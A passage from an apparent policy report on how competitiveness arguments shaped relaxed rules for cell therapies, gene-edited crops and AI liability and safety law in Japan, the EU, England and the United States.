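Physical injury is the easiest harm to recognise, but it is hard to attribute to the early approval scheme. Of the 60 people who had muscle removed for HeartSheet, 11 died, and the PMDA could not rule out a link to the product in six cases. The surgery and the muscle removal also caused complications. Terumo collected no safety data on untreated patients, so nobody knows how many of the other problems would have happened anyway. According to MHLW's *薬事審議会 再生医療等製品・生物由来技術部会における ハートシートの審議の概要について* (2024), the panel that reviewed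 HeartSheet found no safety concerns beyond those known in 2015.

Useless treatment is a clearer harm. At least 56 people had chest surgery to receive a product that nobody could show to work. Another nine had muscle removed but received no treatment because their cells failed the manufacturing standard. The scheme may not have increased these numbers by much, since an ordinary trial would have needed about as many treated patients. But trial participants know they are taking part in an experiment and do not usually pay for it.

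Japan kept its compensation for injured patients when it relaxed approval of cell and gene therapies. A fund financed by manufacturers can pay patients seriously injured by approved products, including these therapies, without proof of negligence. It does not pay patients whose treatment did not work.

A treatment can also harm patients by ruling out a better one. This matters little for HeartSheet, because most of its patients had few options left. It matters more for Elevidys, because children who receive it develop antibodies against the virus that delivers it. They will probably be unable to have a later gene therapy that uses a similar virus, even if that therapy is proven to work and Elevidys is not.

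The public cost has been modest so far. At full price, 56 HeartSheet treatments would cost about ¥830 million, or $5.5 million, before hospital costs. Stemirac's sales in its first five months were ¥44 million, enough for about three patients, according to Pharma Japan's *Stemirac’s 44 Million Yen Sales Within Expectations, Says Nipro President* (2019). But Nipro expected annual sales to peak at ¥3.7 billion, so the cost of an ineffective product could rise quickly if doctors adopted it widely.

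Weak evidence harms future patients, and this may be the scheme's worst effect. After eight years of sales, the data on HeartSheet could not rule out either a small benefit or a large increase in deaths. Doctors elsewhere and companies developing similar products can learn little from that.

The scheme exposed some patients to surgery and expense without demonstrated benefit. There is no good evidence that it raised death rates, but the follow-up studies were too small and too poorly controlled to detect anything except a large increase.

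### Tightening the scheme

The ministry issued its guidance in March 2024, while the PMDA was reviewing HeartSheet. Under it, companies should present a realistic follow-up plan when they first apply and define success statistically before the early trial begins. They should also consider how many hospitals and patients they need and whether they can assign patients at random. The guidance is not binding, and companies may still argue from results that they analysed afterwards.

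Two years later, the ministry approved ReHeart and Amchepry on trials as small as the one behind HeartSheet. The guidance came too late to change the design of these trials, since the ReHeart trial had finished in 2023, and it did not lead the ministry to demand another trial. Hakariya and colleagues want companies to start the confirming trial before approval, as American regulators can now require. That would help with the difficulty of recruiting a control group once a product is on sale.

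Money may be a stronger incentive. The council that sets insurance prices called for a rethink soon after HeartSheet was refused full approval. Pharma Japan reported in November 2025 that the council had backed halving the profit coefficient, which helps set the price of a conditionally approved product. New pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with Elevidys. An industry group, FIRM, warned that the change could discourage research, which is a reasonable concern for small companies with little other income. But a lower price until a product is proved would reduce what the public pays for failures and give companies a reason to finish their follow-up studies early if the price rose on full approval.

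## What did the United States, Britain and the EU change in biotechnology, and what followed?

Japan lowered the evidence that a company needs before it can sell a cell or gene therapy. For crops, the United States, Britain and the European Union changed the rules on whether a new plant needs approval at all. They did so because of gene editing, in which scientists change DNA at a chosen place. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) dates the best-known gene-editing tool, CRISPR, to 2012, eleven years after the EU wrote its main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

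### Judging a plant by its method or its result

Older genetic modification usually adds a gene from an unrelated species, such as a bacterium. Gene editing often only disables or slightly changes one of the plant's own genes, which also happens in nature and in ordinary breeding. Regulators who judge plants by how they were made examine every edited plant, while those who judge by the resulting DNA may exempt any plant whose DNA changes ordinary breeding could have produced. Canada instead examines plants with new traits that might be risky, however the breeder made them.

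The Sainsbury Laboratory, a plant research institute in Norwich, has developed a disease-resistant edited potato, according to Turchi and Cerfonteyn's *Precision Breeding Regulations Now Live*. Suppose the only change in such a potato is one disabled gene, with no foreign DNA left behind.

| Place and period | Legal status of the potato | What the breeder must do before selling it | Label on the food |
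|---|---|---|---|
| EU until July 2028 | GMO | Pass a risk assessment and obtain authorisation | Required |
| EU from 17 July 2028 | Category 1, equivalent to an ordinary plant | Get an authority to verify that status | Not required, though seed needs one |
| England since November 2025 | Precision-bred | Get that status confirmed, then obtain a food authorisation | Not required |
| United States, 2020 to 2024 | Exempt | Nothing, though the breeder could ask for confirmation | Not required |
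| United States since December 2024 | Usually unregulated if it contains no DNA from a plant pest | Nothing, though the breeder can ask whether the rules apply | Not required |

If the edit made the potato tolerate a weedkiller, only the future EU rules would treat it differently. The potato would fall into category 2, which remains under GMO law, because farmers might spray more and weeds might become resistant. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that these risks exist whatever the breeding technique. European farmers already grow weedkiller-tolerant sunflowers that breeders developed without editing, and these needed no GMO authorisation. The EU therefore looks at risky traits only in plants made by certain methods.

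### America's exemption and its annulment

In May 2020 the US Department of Agriculture exempted plants from its biotechnology rules if they had certain small genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. It argued mainly that these plants were no riskier than ordinary ones, a reason that would apply even without foreign competition.

Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. The judge found that the department had not properly justified the exemptions, or its decision to drop a plan to assess whether engineered plants might become harmful weeds. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* reports that the court left earlier decisions in place, partly because the department had already exempted at least 99 plants. The American Society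 of Plant Biologists' *Federal Judge Vacates USDA Rule Regulating Biotech Crops* reports that more than 200 crops went through the 2020 process in four years. On those figures, roughly half needed no review.

The department's plant-health agency, APHIS, then went back to its earlier rules, which mainly cover plants that contain DNA from a plant pest, such as the bacterium often used to carry genes into crops. An edited potato without such DNA was usually outside the rules before 2020 and is usually outside them again. The court's decision therefore did more to slow crops with added genes, which lost a quicker route through the department, than to bring simple edits under review.

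### A commission that named China

Four months after the ruling, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, set up by Congress, made a much more direct competitiveness argument. It wanted the United States to outrun China "in the biotechnology race" and to slow China down, according to the National Law Review. The contents page of its report, *An action plan for American security and prosperity* (2025), lists sections on where the United States is falling behind and how China is closing the gap. According to CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, the commission gave the country three years to act or risk a setback from which it might never recover.

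The commission asked Congress to simplify routes to market and better prepare regulators for new products. In a follow-up paper in January 2026, it blamed slow American approvals on laws written before biotechnology existed, and claimed that China and other countries let developers move faster (Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products*).

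The argument that American rules put breeders at a disadvantage is weak for edited crops. China simplified its procedure in 2022 but still requires a safety certificate, while an American breeder can usually sell an edited potato without seeking approval. The argument is stronger for farm animals. The Food and Drug Administration reviews edited animals under its rules for animal drugs, and it approved a virus-resistant pig only in April 2025, after Brazil and Colombia had cleared it.

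Slow American approvals may also explain little of China's rise. According to CSIS, the commission itself noted that China had made biotechnology a strategic priority for 20 years. If public money and planning produced China's lead, faster American approvals would not remove it.

### England's break with EU rules

In his first speech as prime minister, in July 2019, Boris Johnson promised to free British bioscience from rules against genetic modification and to develop blight-resistant crops. Britain was leaving the EU, whose highest court had ruled a year earlier that gene-edited plants counted as genetically modified organisms.

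The government relaxed the rules on field trials in 2022, and Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023. An organism is "precision-bred" if its edited features are stable and could all have come from traditional breeding. The regulations that allow sales took effect on 13 November 2025. They apply only in England and so far cover only plants. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the environment and farming ministry, shops in Scotland and Wales may sell the products but farmers there may not grow the plants, and Northern Ireland allows neither.

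Competitiveness was one of several reasons for England's precision breeding rules. *UK's Precision Breeding Act for Plants Signed into Law* (2025), from ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, describes the regulations as a way to make England a "world leader in agri-food innovation". But when the rules reached the courts, a Defra official defended them mainly on scientific grounds, as a more proportionate way to regulate plants by their characteristics.

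The campaign group Beyond GM, two organic producers and a food journalist brought that case. Organic farmers must keep edited plants out of their supply chains, but the regulations don't require food labels or a warning to neighbours before planting. In the High Court's *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State for Environment* (2026), a Defra official accepted that organic farmers might need measures such as buffer strips to prevent contamination, but said existing farming practices could provide them.

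On 4 June 2026 the judge ruled against the government, finding that the Act gave the minister power to require labels, although officials had told the minister it did not (Farmers Weekly, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*). The finding concerned how the minister reached the decision, so it is not evidence that the plants are dangerous. The court was due to consider in November what to do about the regulations (Case 2026, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*). GMWatch, a group that opposes the technology, reports that the government decided within weeks of the ruling to keep its policy of not requiring labels (*Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid to prevent unlawful GMO regulations*).

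Trade may limit England's freedom more than the court does. According to Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, the English rules will stay until 2028 under a new food-trade agreement with the EU, but their future after that is uncertain. Britain also agreed to follow EU rules on pesticides in full. The agreement reduces border checks and paperwork for food exporters, so firms that sell to Europe gain from common rules. They can defend those rules on grounds of competitiveness, and plant breeders who prefer separate rules can use the same argument.

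### The EU's own relaxation

The EU adopted its law on "new genomic techniques" on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then (European Commission). The law's Category 1 covers plants whose edits fall within limits on size and number and could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding.

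The law's preamble lists the competitiveness of European farming and food among its aims, along with sustainability and food security. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the European Parliament, also spoke of building "a more competitive and innovative Europe" (Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*).

The competitiveness argument is most convincing on enforcement. When an edit produces DNA identical to that of an ordinary plant, no laboratory test can tell the two apart. An importer could bring in edited grain without declaring it, and inspectors could not prove it was edited, while a European breeder who declared an edited plant would face years of assessment. This is one of the few cases in which a rule that applies equally to everyone could put domestic firms at a disadvantage. But the new law also opens the market to foreign breeders.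 Corteva, an American company, holds many of the important patents on plant editing, so it may gain as much as any European firm.

### Labels, patents and environmental checks

Opponents make three main objections to the EU law. Some are taking it to court, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*.

The first concerns labels. Category 1 seed must carry a label, so farmers will be able to identify it (Mondaq's *EU trilogue opens regulatory pathway for plants developed using new genomic techniques*), but shoppers will not be able to identify food made from it. Supporters reply that a label would imply a difference that does not exist in the product. That is a fair answer about safety, but some people object to the method itself, and organic farming rules forbid it whatever the product contains.

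Critics of the EU law object that breeders can patent edited plants but not plant varieties produced by ordinary crossing. GMWatch's *Biotech lobby groups are set to trap farmers and breeders* (2026) argues that this will concentrate the seed market. A small breeder could also face a patent claim over a trait that appeared naturally in its plants, and would struggle to prove where the trait came from. The final law requires more openness about patents but doesn't ban them. The problem comes mainly from patent law, although dropping the safety assessment will make it more common by bringing more patented seed to market.

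The environmental objection is that category 1 plants will need no risk assessment. *High Court to hear challenge over changes to regulation* (2026), by Leigh Day, the lawyers in the English case, mentions unintended mutations and long-term ecological effects. Unintended mutations are a weak reason to single out gene editing, because breeders have used radiation and chemicals for decades to cause large numbers of random mutations, and the EU exempts those plants from GMO checks. The ecological worry is more serious, because limits on the size and number of edits do not stop a plant from spreading. A drought-tolerant grass might spread into wild land even if its DNA differed from its parent's by a single letter.

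### The Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed a separate Biotech Act in December 2025, mainly for medicines. It would speed up clinical trial approvals and extend the monopoly on some new drugs. EU ministers agreed on an accompanying directive in June 2026 (Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026)) but disagreed about the longer monopolies (Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026)). An agenda from the Council of the EU (2026) shows that national officials were still working through the changes to clinical trials in July. The act had not become law by late November.

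Redacción Médica's *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca* (2026) reports that drug companies see the act as a way to compete with China and the United States. In their own study, the companies expect faster approval of trials but warn that hospitals are slow to start them, which no change to the approval deadline would fix. The Commission is also testing faster approval of multinational trials in a pilot scheme, so some of the gain may be possible without a new law. Longer monopolies would not reduce safety, but they would raise prices for patients and health insurers.

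### What has reached the market

Gene-edited food went on sale in the United States before the 2020 rule, but exempting a plant from review does not create demand for it. In 2019 a company called Calyxt began selling oil from gene-edited soybeans to restaurants, and the company never became profitable.

In England, the government's *Precision breeding register* (2025) opened without any entries. Rothamsted Research, which has run field trials of edited wheat and of camelina, an oilseed crop, said the new rules gave its crops a real chance of becoming commercial products. In May 2026 campaigners were still warning that edited food "could soon" reach supermarkets (Portas, *Meet your new gene edited food*, 2026). In the EU, breeders cannot use the lighter rules until 2028.

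Genetically modified food has had too little use in Europe for anyone to measure harm from it. Americans have had more exposure, but nobody there has to label the food or track who eats it, so a harm rate can't be calculated. Several things could also count as harm.

| Possible harm | Who would bear it | What researchers would need to count |
|---|---|---|
| Illness or allergy | People who eat the food | Cases per million consumers, compared with the ordinary variety |
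| Spread into the wild, resistant weeds or fewer pollinators | The public and other farmers | Changes per thousand hectares planted |
| Contamination of organic crops | Organic farmers | Lost certifications and the cost of preventing them |
| A more concentrated seed market | Small breeders and farmers | Seed prices, patent disputes and the number of independent breeders |
| Loss of choice | People who want to avoid edited food | The amount of edited food sold without a label |

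Researchers would also have to subtract the harm that a new crop prevents by replacing older practices. British growers often spray potatoes against blight ten or more times a season, so a blight-resistant potato could considerably reduce the exposure of wildlife and farm workers to fungicide.

Without labels, illness caused by an edited food would be hard to detect. If a million people ate a food that caused an allergic reaction in one in 100,000, ten would fall ill, and neither they nor their doctors would have any reason to suspect the food. Even strict product liability would help them little, because they would still have to prove what caused the reaction. Dropping traceability therefore weakens liability even if liability law stays the same.

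Farmers can also have difficulty recovering losses from contamination, even when they know the source. Steve Marsh, an organic farmer in Western Australia, lost organic certification for about 70% of his land after genetically modified canola blew in from a neighbour's farm. He sued for negligence and nuisance but lost in 2014, because the neighbour had grown a legal crop in an ordinary way.

The EU plans to monitor the economic, environmental and social effects of gene-edited plants once they are on sale, according to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* (2026). Since tests often cannot identify these plants after harvest, monitoring will have to rely on seed labels and sales records. If authorities recorded where farmers planted the seed, researchers could at least compare those areas with similar ones nearby.

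## Why did the EU drop its AI liability law and delay its AI safety rules?

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two liability laws. The revised Product Liability Directive passed and applies from 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the other, the AI Liability Directive, in October 2025, before the full European Parliament had voted on it. Nine months later the EU postponed the main safety rules in its AI Act, days before they were due to start. Officials presented both decisions as simplifying the rules for businesses.

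### How the directive would have helped victims

The AI Act requires firms to reduce the risks of high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring, lending and policing, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. They must use other laws, which usually require them to prove that someone was careless and that this caused their loss. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) argued that AI can make this proof impossible or too expensive, because outsiders cannot see why a system produced a particular result.

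EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* shows that the proposal kept fault-based liability and changed only the rules of proof. A court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant showed that the claim was plausible. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty as the claimant alleged. The court would also presume that a company's carelessness had influenced the AI system's output if this was reasonably likely. The company could rebut either presumption with its own evidence.

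The Commission chose these tools because they were mild. It decided against making companies disprove every claim because it thought that might hamper innovation, and it left the question of strict liability to a review planned for five years after the directive became national law.

### A rejected job applicant

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) cited AI recruitment services as an example of where victims would need evidence. In an invented case, Marta, a 55-year-old accountant, applies for a job and is refused eleven minutes later. The employer's software ranks the applicants and automatically rejects the lower half, and she suspects that it marks down older people.

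EU equality law already requires the employer to prove that there was no age discrimination once she presents facts that suggest it. But she has difficulty finding those facts. In 2012, in a case brought by an engineer, Galina Meister, the EU's highest court held that rejected applicants have no automatic right to know whether the firm hired someone else, although judges may count a complete refusal to disclose against the employer.

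Equality law does not generally cover the company that made the software, so Marta would have to sue it under fault-based liability rules. Suppose the company trained the software on past hiring decisions that favoured younger people and never checked the data for bias. That would breach the AI Act's data-quality duty for high-risk systems.

| What Marta needs | Without the directive | With the directive |
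|---|---|---|
| The company's records | Depends on national court procedure | A court can order disclosure if her claim is plausible |
| Proof that the company was careless | She must supply it | She must supply it, unless the company defies a disclosure order |
| Proof that the carelessness affected her ranking | She must supply it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely |
| Proof that the ranking caused her loss | She must supply it | She must supply it |
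| A national law that compensates this kind of loss | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |

The presumption matters because bias often shows up only in statistics. Suppose the software rejects 70% of applicants over 50, when an unbiased version would reject 50%. Then 20 of every 70 rejected older applicants were rejected because of the bias, so the chance that Marta was one of them is 29%. If the court requires her to show that bias more likely than not caused her rejection, she loses, and so does every other older applicant who sues alone. Under the directive, the court could presume that bias was the cause, and the company would have to show that she would have been rejected anyway, perhaps by running her application through a corrected version.

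The proposal did not specify whether 29% counts as "reasonably likely". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, criticises other thresholds as vague and identifies a larger gap. The preamble suggested that the directive would not cover harm from a human decision when the AI system only gave advice. If a recruiter had glanced at the ranking before rejecting Marta, the software company could have argued that the directive did not apply. Frattone thinks courts could have closed the gap by asking whether the ranking had largely determined the decision.

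### The Commission's business case for the directive

In 2022 the Commission argued that the directive would help European firms. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that did not yet use AI but planned to named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. A study for the Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, because firms would face less uncertainty when selling across borders.

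This evidence was thin. The survey figure does not show whether firms feared lawsuits or were simply unsure of the law, and clearer rules for victims would solve only the second problem. The estimated gain was also small for an economy of the EU's size. Still, in the Commission's consultation, easing the burden of proof had more support among small businesses than among large ones, which does not fit the idea that European start-ups needed protection from the directive.

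### Why the Commission gave up

The proposal waited two years while legislators finished the AI Act. It then collapsed within months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Commission sends Parliament and governments a version updated to match the AI Act |
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, publishes his report on European competitiveness |
| October 2024 | Member states' comments show broad doubts about the proposal |
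| December 2024 | A new Commission takes office, with Henna Virkkunen in charge of technology |
| 11 February 2025 | US Vice President JD Vance criticises European AI regulation in Paris; the Commission adopts a work programme that lists the directive for withdrawal |
| 6 October 2025 | The Commission formally withdraws the proposal |

The official reason for dropping the liability law was "no foreseeable agreement", and the record of governments' views supports it. Nannini (2025) reports in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that France thought the proposal might "do more harm than good" and that Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations. Several countries had no comparable procedure for disclosing evidence before a trial. Even governments that liked the aim, such as the Dutch and Swedish, found the text too complicated. Sasdelli writes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules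 withdrawn* that diplomats had been indifferent to the proposal since 2022.

The Commission's official reason does not explain why it gave up on the AI liability directive in February 2025. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the withdrawn proposals had been stuck, sometimes for many years, according to *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025). But legislators had paused this one on purpose, and the updated text was only seven months old. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on it, had just begun consulting industry. The European Parliament's official timeline, *AI liability directive*, shows that he planned a final vote in Parliament for February 2026.

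The Draghi report is part of the explanation. It said that "the EU's regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation" and counted around 100 tech-focused EU laws. It came out after governments had lost interest, so it cannot have caused their opposition. It could have changed the Commission's own view, since the Commission was still improving the AI liability directive two months before the report and dropped it five months after. However, the report also blamed differences between national laws, which the directive would have reduced.

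Vance's speech probably mattered least. The Commission adopted its programme on the day he spoke, but all the commissioners had to approve it, so it must have been drafted earlier. American pressure may still have had some influence before the speech, because the new US administration's hostility to European technology rules was already well known. Nannini thinks the timing suggests a deliberate move towards American priorities, but the dates are not enough to establish this.

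The most direct evidence is in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which reports that Virkkunen pushed strongly for withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify rules for business. It also reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was not fully committed to defending it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was also promising to "cut red tape", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). Voss said technology lobbyists were probably to blame.

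Opposition from governments was probably enough to block the AI Liability Directive, but concerns about competitiveness led the Commission to abandon it instead of rewriting it. Without the push for simplification, the proposal might have remained pending for years without becoming law.

Some members of Parliament felt that the Commission had broken a bargain. In April 2025 Voss and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei wrote that negotiators had left safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. But Parliament was divided, and in May its internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary". In December 2025, after the formal withdrawal, the legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge it legally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

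Nobody has yet lost a claim because of the withdrawal. Even on Voss's timetable, Parliament would have voted in early 2026. Governments would then have had to agree, and countries would have had two years to change their laws. The directive would have covered only harm that occurred after that, so it could not have helped anyone like Marta before 2028.

### What victims can use now

People harmed by a defective AI system can still claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive also covers apps and cloud services, and it takes account of a maker's power to fix faults through updates after the sale. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that victims can in some circumstances claim from online platforms and fulfilment companies as well as importers. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property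 and loss of private data.

The directive does not compensate people for discrimination, invasion of privacy, damage to reputation or purely financial loss. Someone injured by a delivery robot has a strong claim, but someone rejected by hiring software because of their age cannot claim under the directive.

Many EU countries were slow to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, found that only three of the 27 were ready.

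| Progress by about August 2026 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 3 | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden |
| Early steps | 7 | Including France, Ireland and Austria |
| No known progress | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law in October 2026, so at least four countries were ready by early December, and others had planned to finish in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, victims normally cannot enforce the directive itself against a company and must rely on the old national law, under which it is often unclear whether standalone software is a product. Judges must interpret that law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive.

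National laws will still differ after all 27 countries have implemented the directive. It lets a maker avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may drop this defence. Finland does not allow it, while Germany allows it for most products. The choice could matter a great deal for AI systems, because their makers often don't foresee their faults.

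Outside product liability, victims depend on national fault-based rules and specialised laws. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, says that victims of AI discrimination can still claim compensation and that outcomes do not usually differ much between countries. Frattone is less confident that victims can get evidence, and points to a 2014 German ruling that let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret. European data protection law has since improved access. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that people can demand an explanation of how such a system used their data. Marta could use this right because software alone rejected her, but an explanation of her own result would not show how the company had tested for bias.

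### Did withdrawal make the law simpler?

Nannini argues that dropping the liability law worked against the European firms the decision was meant to help. Without common rules on evidence and proof, a start-up that sells AI in several EU countries has to pay for legal advice in each. Large American companies can afford this more easily, so the decision may favour them. EU countries may also write their own AI liability laws after a scandal, which would make national rules differ even more.

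Nannini is right about the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size. The directive would have set only minimum rules, so countries could have adopted rules more favourable to victims, and each would have kept its own definitions of fault and damage. Companies would still have needed lawyers who knew each country's law. Frattone concludes for this reason that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Much of Nannini's evidence on cost also concerns other laws. One study he cites found that the EU's data protection regulation cut companies' profits by 8.1% on average. That regulation applies in every member state, so the finding shows that a common rule can be expensive, which supports the Commission's argument more than his.

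Industry groups replied that the directive duplicated the revised Product Liability Directive. This was largely true for physical injuries, but not for discrimination and financial loss, where equality and data protection law fill only part of the gap. Victims of physical injury need not prove carelessness under the revised directive, so they would gain little from help in proving it. Czechia made the stronger objection that nobody had produced court cases in which victims had failed for lack of such a law. But people who cannot get evidence often do not sue, so few such cases would exist even if the problem were common.

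In September 2024, a study by Parliament's research service proposed replacing the AI directive, which each country would write into its own law, with a single regulation on software liability that would apply directly in every country. A regulation would have met Nannini's concern about fragmentation better than the Commission's text did. But governments that disliked a modest change to their court procedures were unlikely to welcome a regulation that changed more.

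### The delay to the AI Act

The EU's second relaxation became law much faster. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. It took effect as Regulation 2026/1744 on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before firms would have had to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in sensitive uses.

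| What the duty covers | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The high-risk duties include managing risks, checking training data, keeping records, allowing human oversight and achieving appropriate accuracy. The law does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to test its data for bias. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details, and a firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission requested standards in ten areas in 2023, but they were not ready in time. Some countries had also not set up the authorities to enforce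 the rules.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the new dates to these gaps and says that keeping the old ones would have raised firms' costs too much. This reason would hold even if Europe had no foreign rivals, because a small company could have spent heavily on its own bias tests and then had to start again when the standard appeared. The preamble mentions competitiveness in a passage about firms that must follow both the AI Act and other product rules. Competitiveness was one reason for the package as a whole, but a weaker one for the delay.

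The Commission originally proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and governments replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and firms that help to write the standards gain nothing by working slowly. But the duties will not start early if the standards are finished early, and if the standards are late again, firms will have the same argument for another delay.

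The delay will also have effects after the new dates. A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. The exemption matters less for software that companies often redesign, but it gives them a reason to avoid major improvements.

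### Simplification or deregulation?

The legislators wrote that the changes would ease compliance without reducing protection. Digital-rights groups saw the Commission's plans as a retreat from existing safeguards. An independent online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, supports the legislators' view, arguing that the law rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans.

That defence is not quite accurate. From February 2025, firms had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that fewer AI systems in products count as high-risk, and simplifies what firms must register when they judge their own systems not to be high-risk.

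Some of the changes do simplify the rules. AI in machinery will fall mainly under the EU's machinery law, so its makers will not have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028, and protection will stay the same only if it does so properly. The changes also allow more firms to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in their systems, which loosens a privacy rule to reduce discrimination.

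The new bans are stricter than anything in the original Act. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and they have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A firm breaks them if it sells a system designed to produce such material, or if its general image generator foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The law also gives the EU's AI Office more power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

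These additions do not make up for the delay, because they protect different people. Until December 2027, the maker of Marta's hiring software has no duty under the AI Act to check its training data for bias, so her lawyer cannot cite a breach of that duty as evidence of carelessness in a national court. Even if the liability directive had passed, its presumption against the maker would not have applied without a breach.

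## How did the competitiveness argument shape AI rules in Japan, the United States and Britain?

The EU wrote detailed safety rules for AI and then delayed them. Japan, Britain and the US federal government had no comparable law, so politicians there have mostly used the competitiveness argument against writing one. The argument prevailed in Japan. In Washington it has so far prevented binding federal rules, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. In 2024 Britain's government promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it still hasn't introduced one.

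### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, traces the law to a 2024 white paper that set the goal of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country".

Officials pointed to low AI investment in Japan. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment there at about $680 million in 2023, twelfth in the world, against $67 billion in the United States. American investment per person was about 37 times as high as Japan's.

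AI safety rules cannot have caused this gap, because Japan had no AI law in 2023. Germany and France each attracted more than twice as much investment as Japan that year, while the EU was finishing its AI Act. The government's best answer is that investors also worry about future rules, and a law that signals light regulation may reassure them. FPF notes that data, computing power and skilled workers matter as well.

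The Act sets out principles and creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs. Businesses' only duty is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and they face no penalty if they don't. The government can investigate violations of people's rights and advise the firms involved. It could probably also name firms publicly in serious cases, according to Japanese press reports that FPF cites. FPF thinks this may deter companies that value their reputations, but the effect depends on whether officials are willing to name them. In December 2025 the headquarters added guidelines, which the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes as voluntary and risk-based.

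The competitiveness argument met little resistance in Japan's parliament, where the largest opposition party also voted for the Act. South Korea's AI law, which FPF compares with Japan's, also aims to strengthen national competitiveness, but it requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

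### What Japanese law still requires

The Act did not loosen liability. Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for lawyers, lists the Civil Code, the Product Liability Act and the Penal Code as the main laws that apply to AI. *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (April 2026), from the economy ministry, METI, explains how the ministry thinks the first two apply.

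Liability under Japan's Civil Code is generally based on fault, so a victim must show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to avoid it. Product liability covers only movable objects, which excludes software on its own. If faulty software made a delivery robot knock down a pedestrian, she could sue the manufacturer over a defective robot. A job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software could not use product liability.

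METI divides AI into two kinds according to how people use it.

| | Assistive AI | Substitutive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Helps a person who makes the final decision | Replaces some or all of a person's judgement |
| Example in the guidance | Software that suggests delivery routes | Possibly robots that move around by themselves |
| Main question about the business using it | Did the person take proper care over the decision? | Harder to judge, because there may be no human decision to examine |

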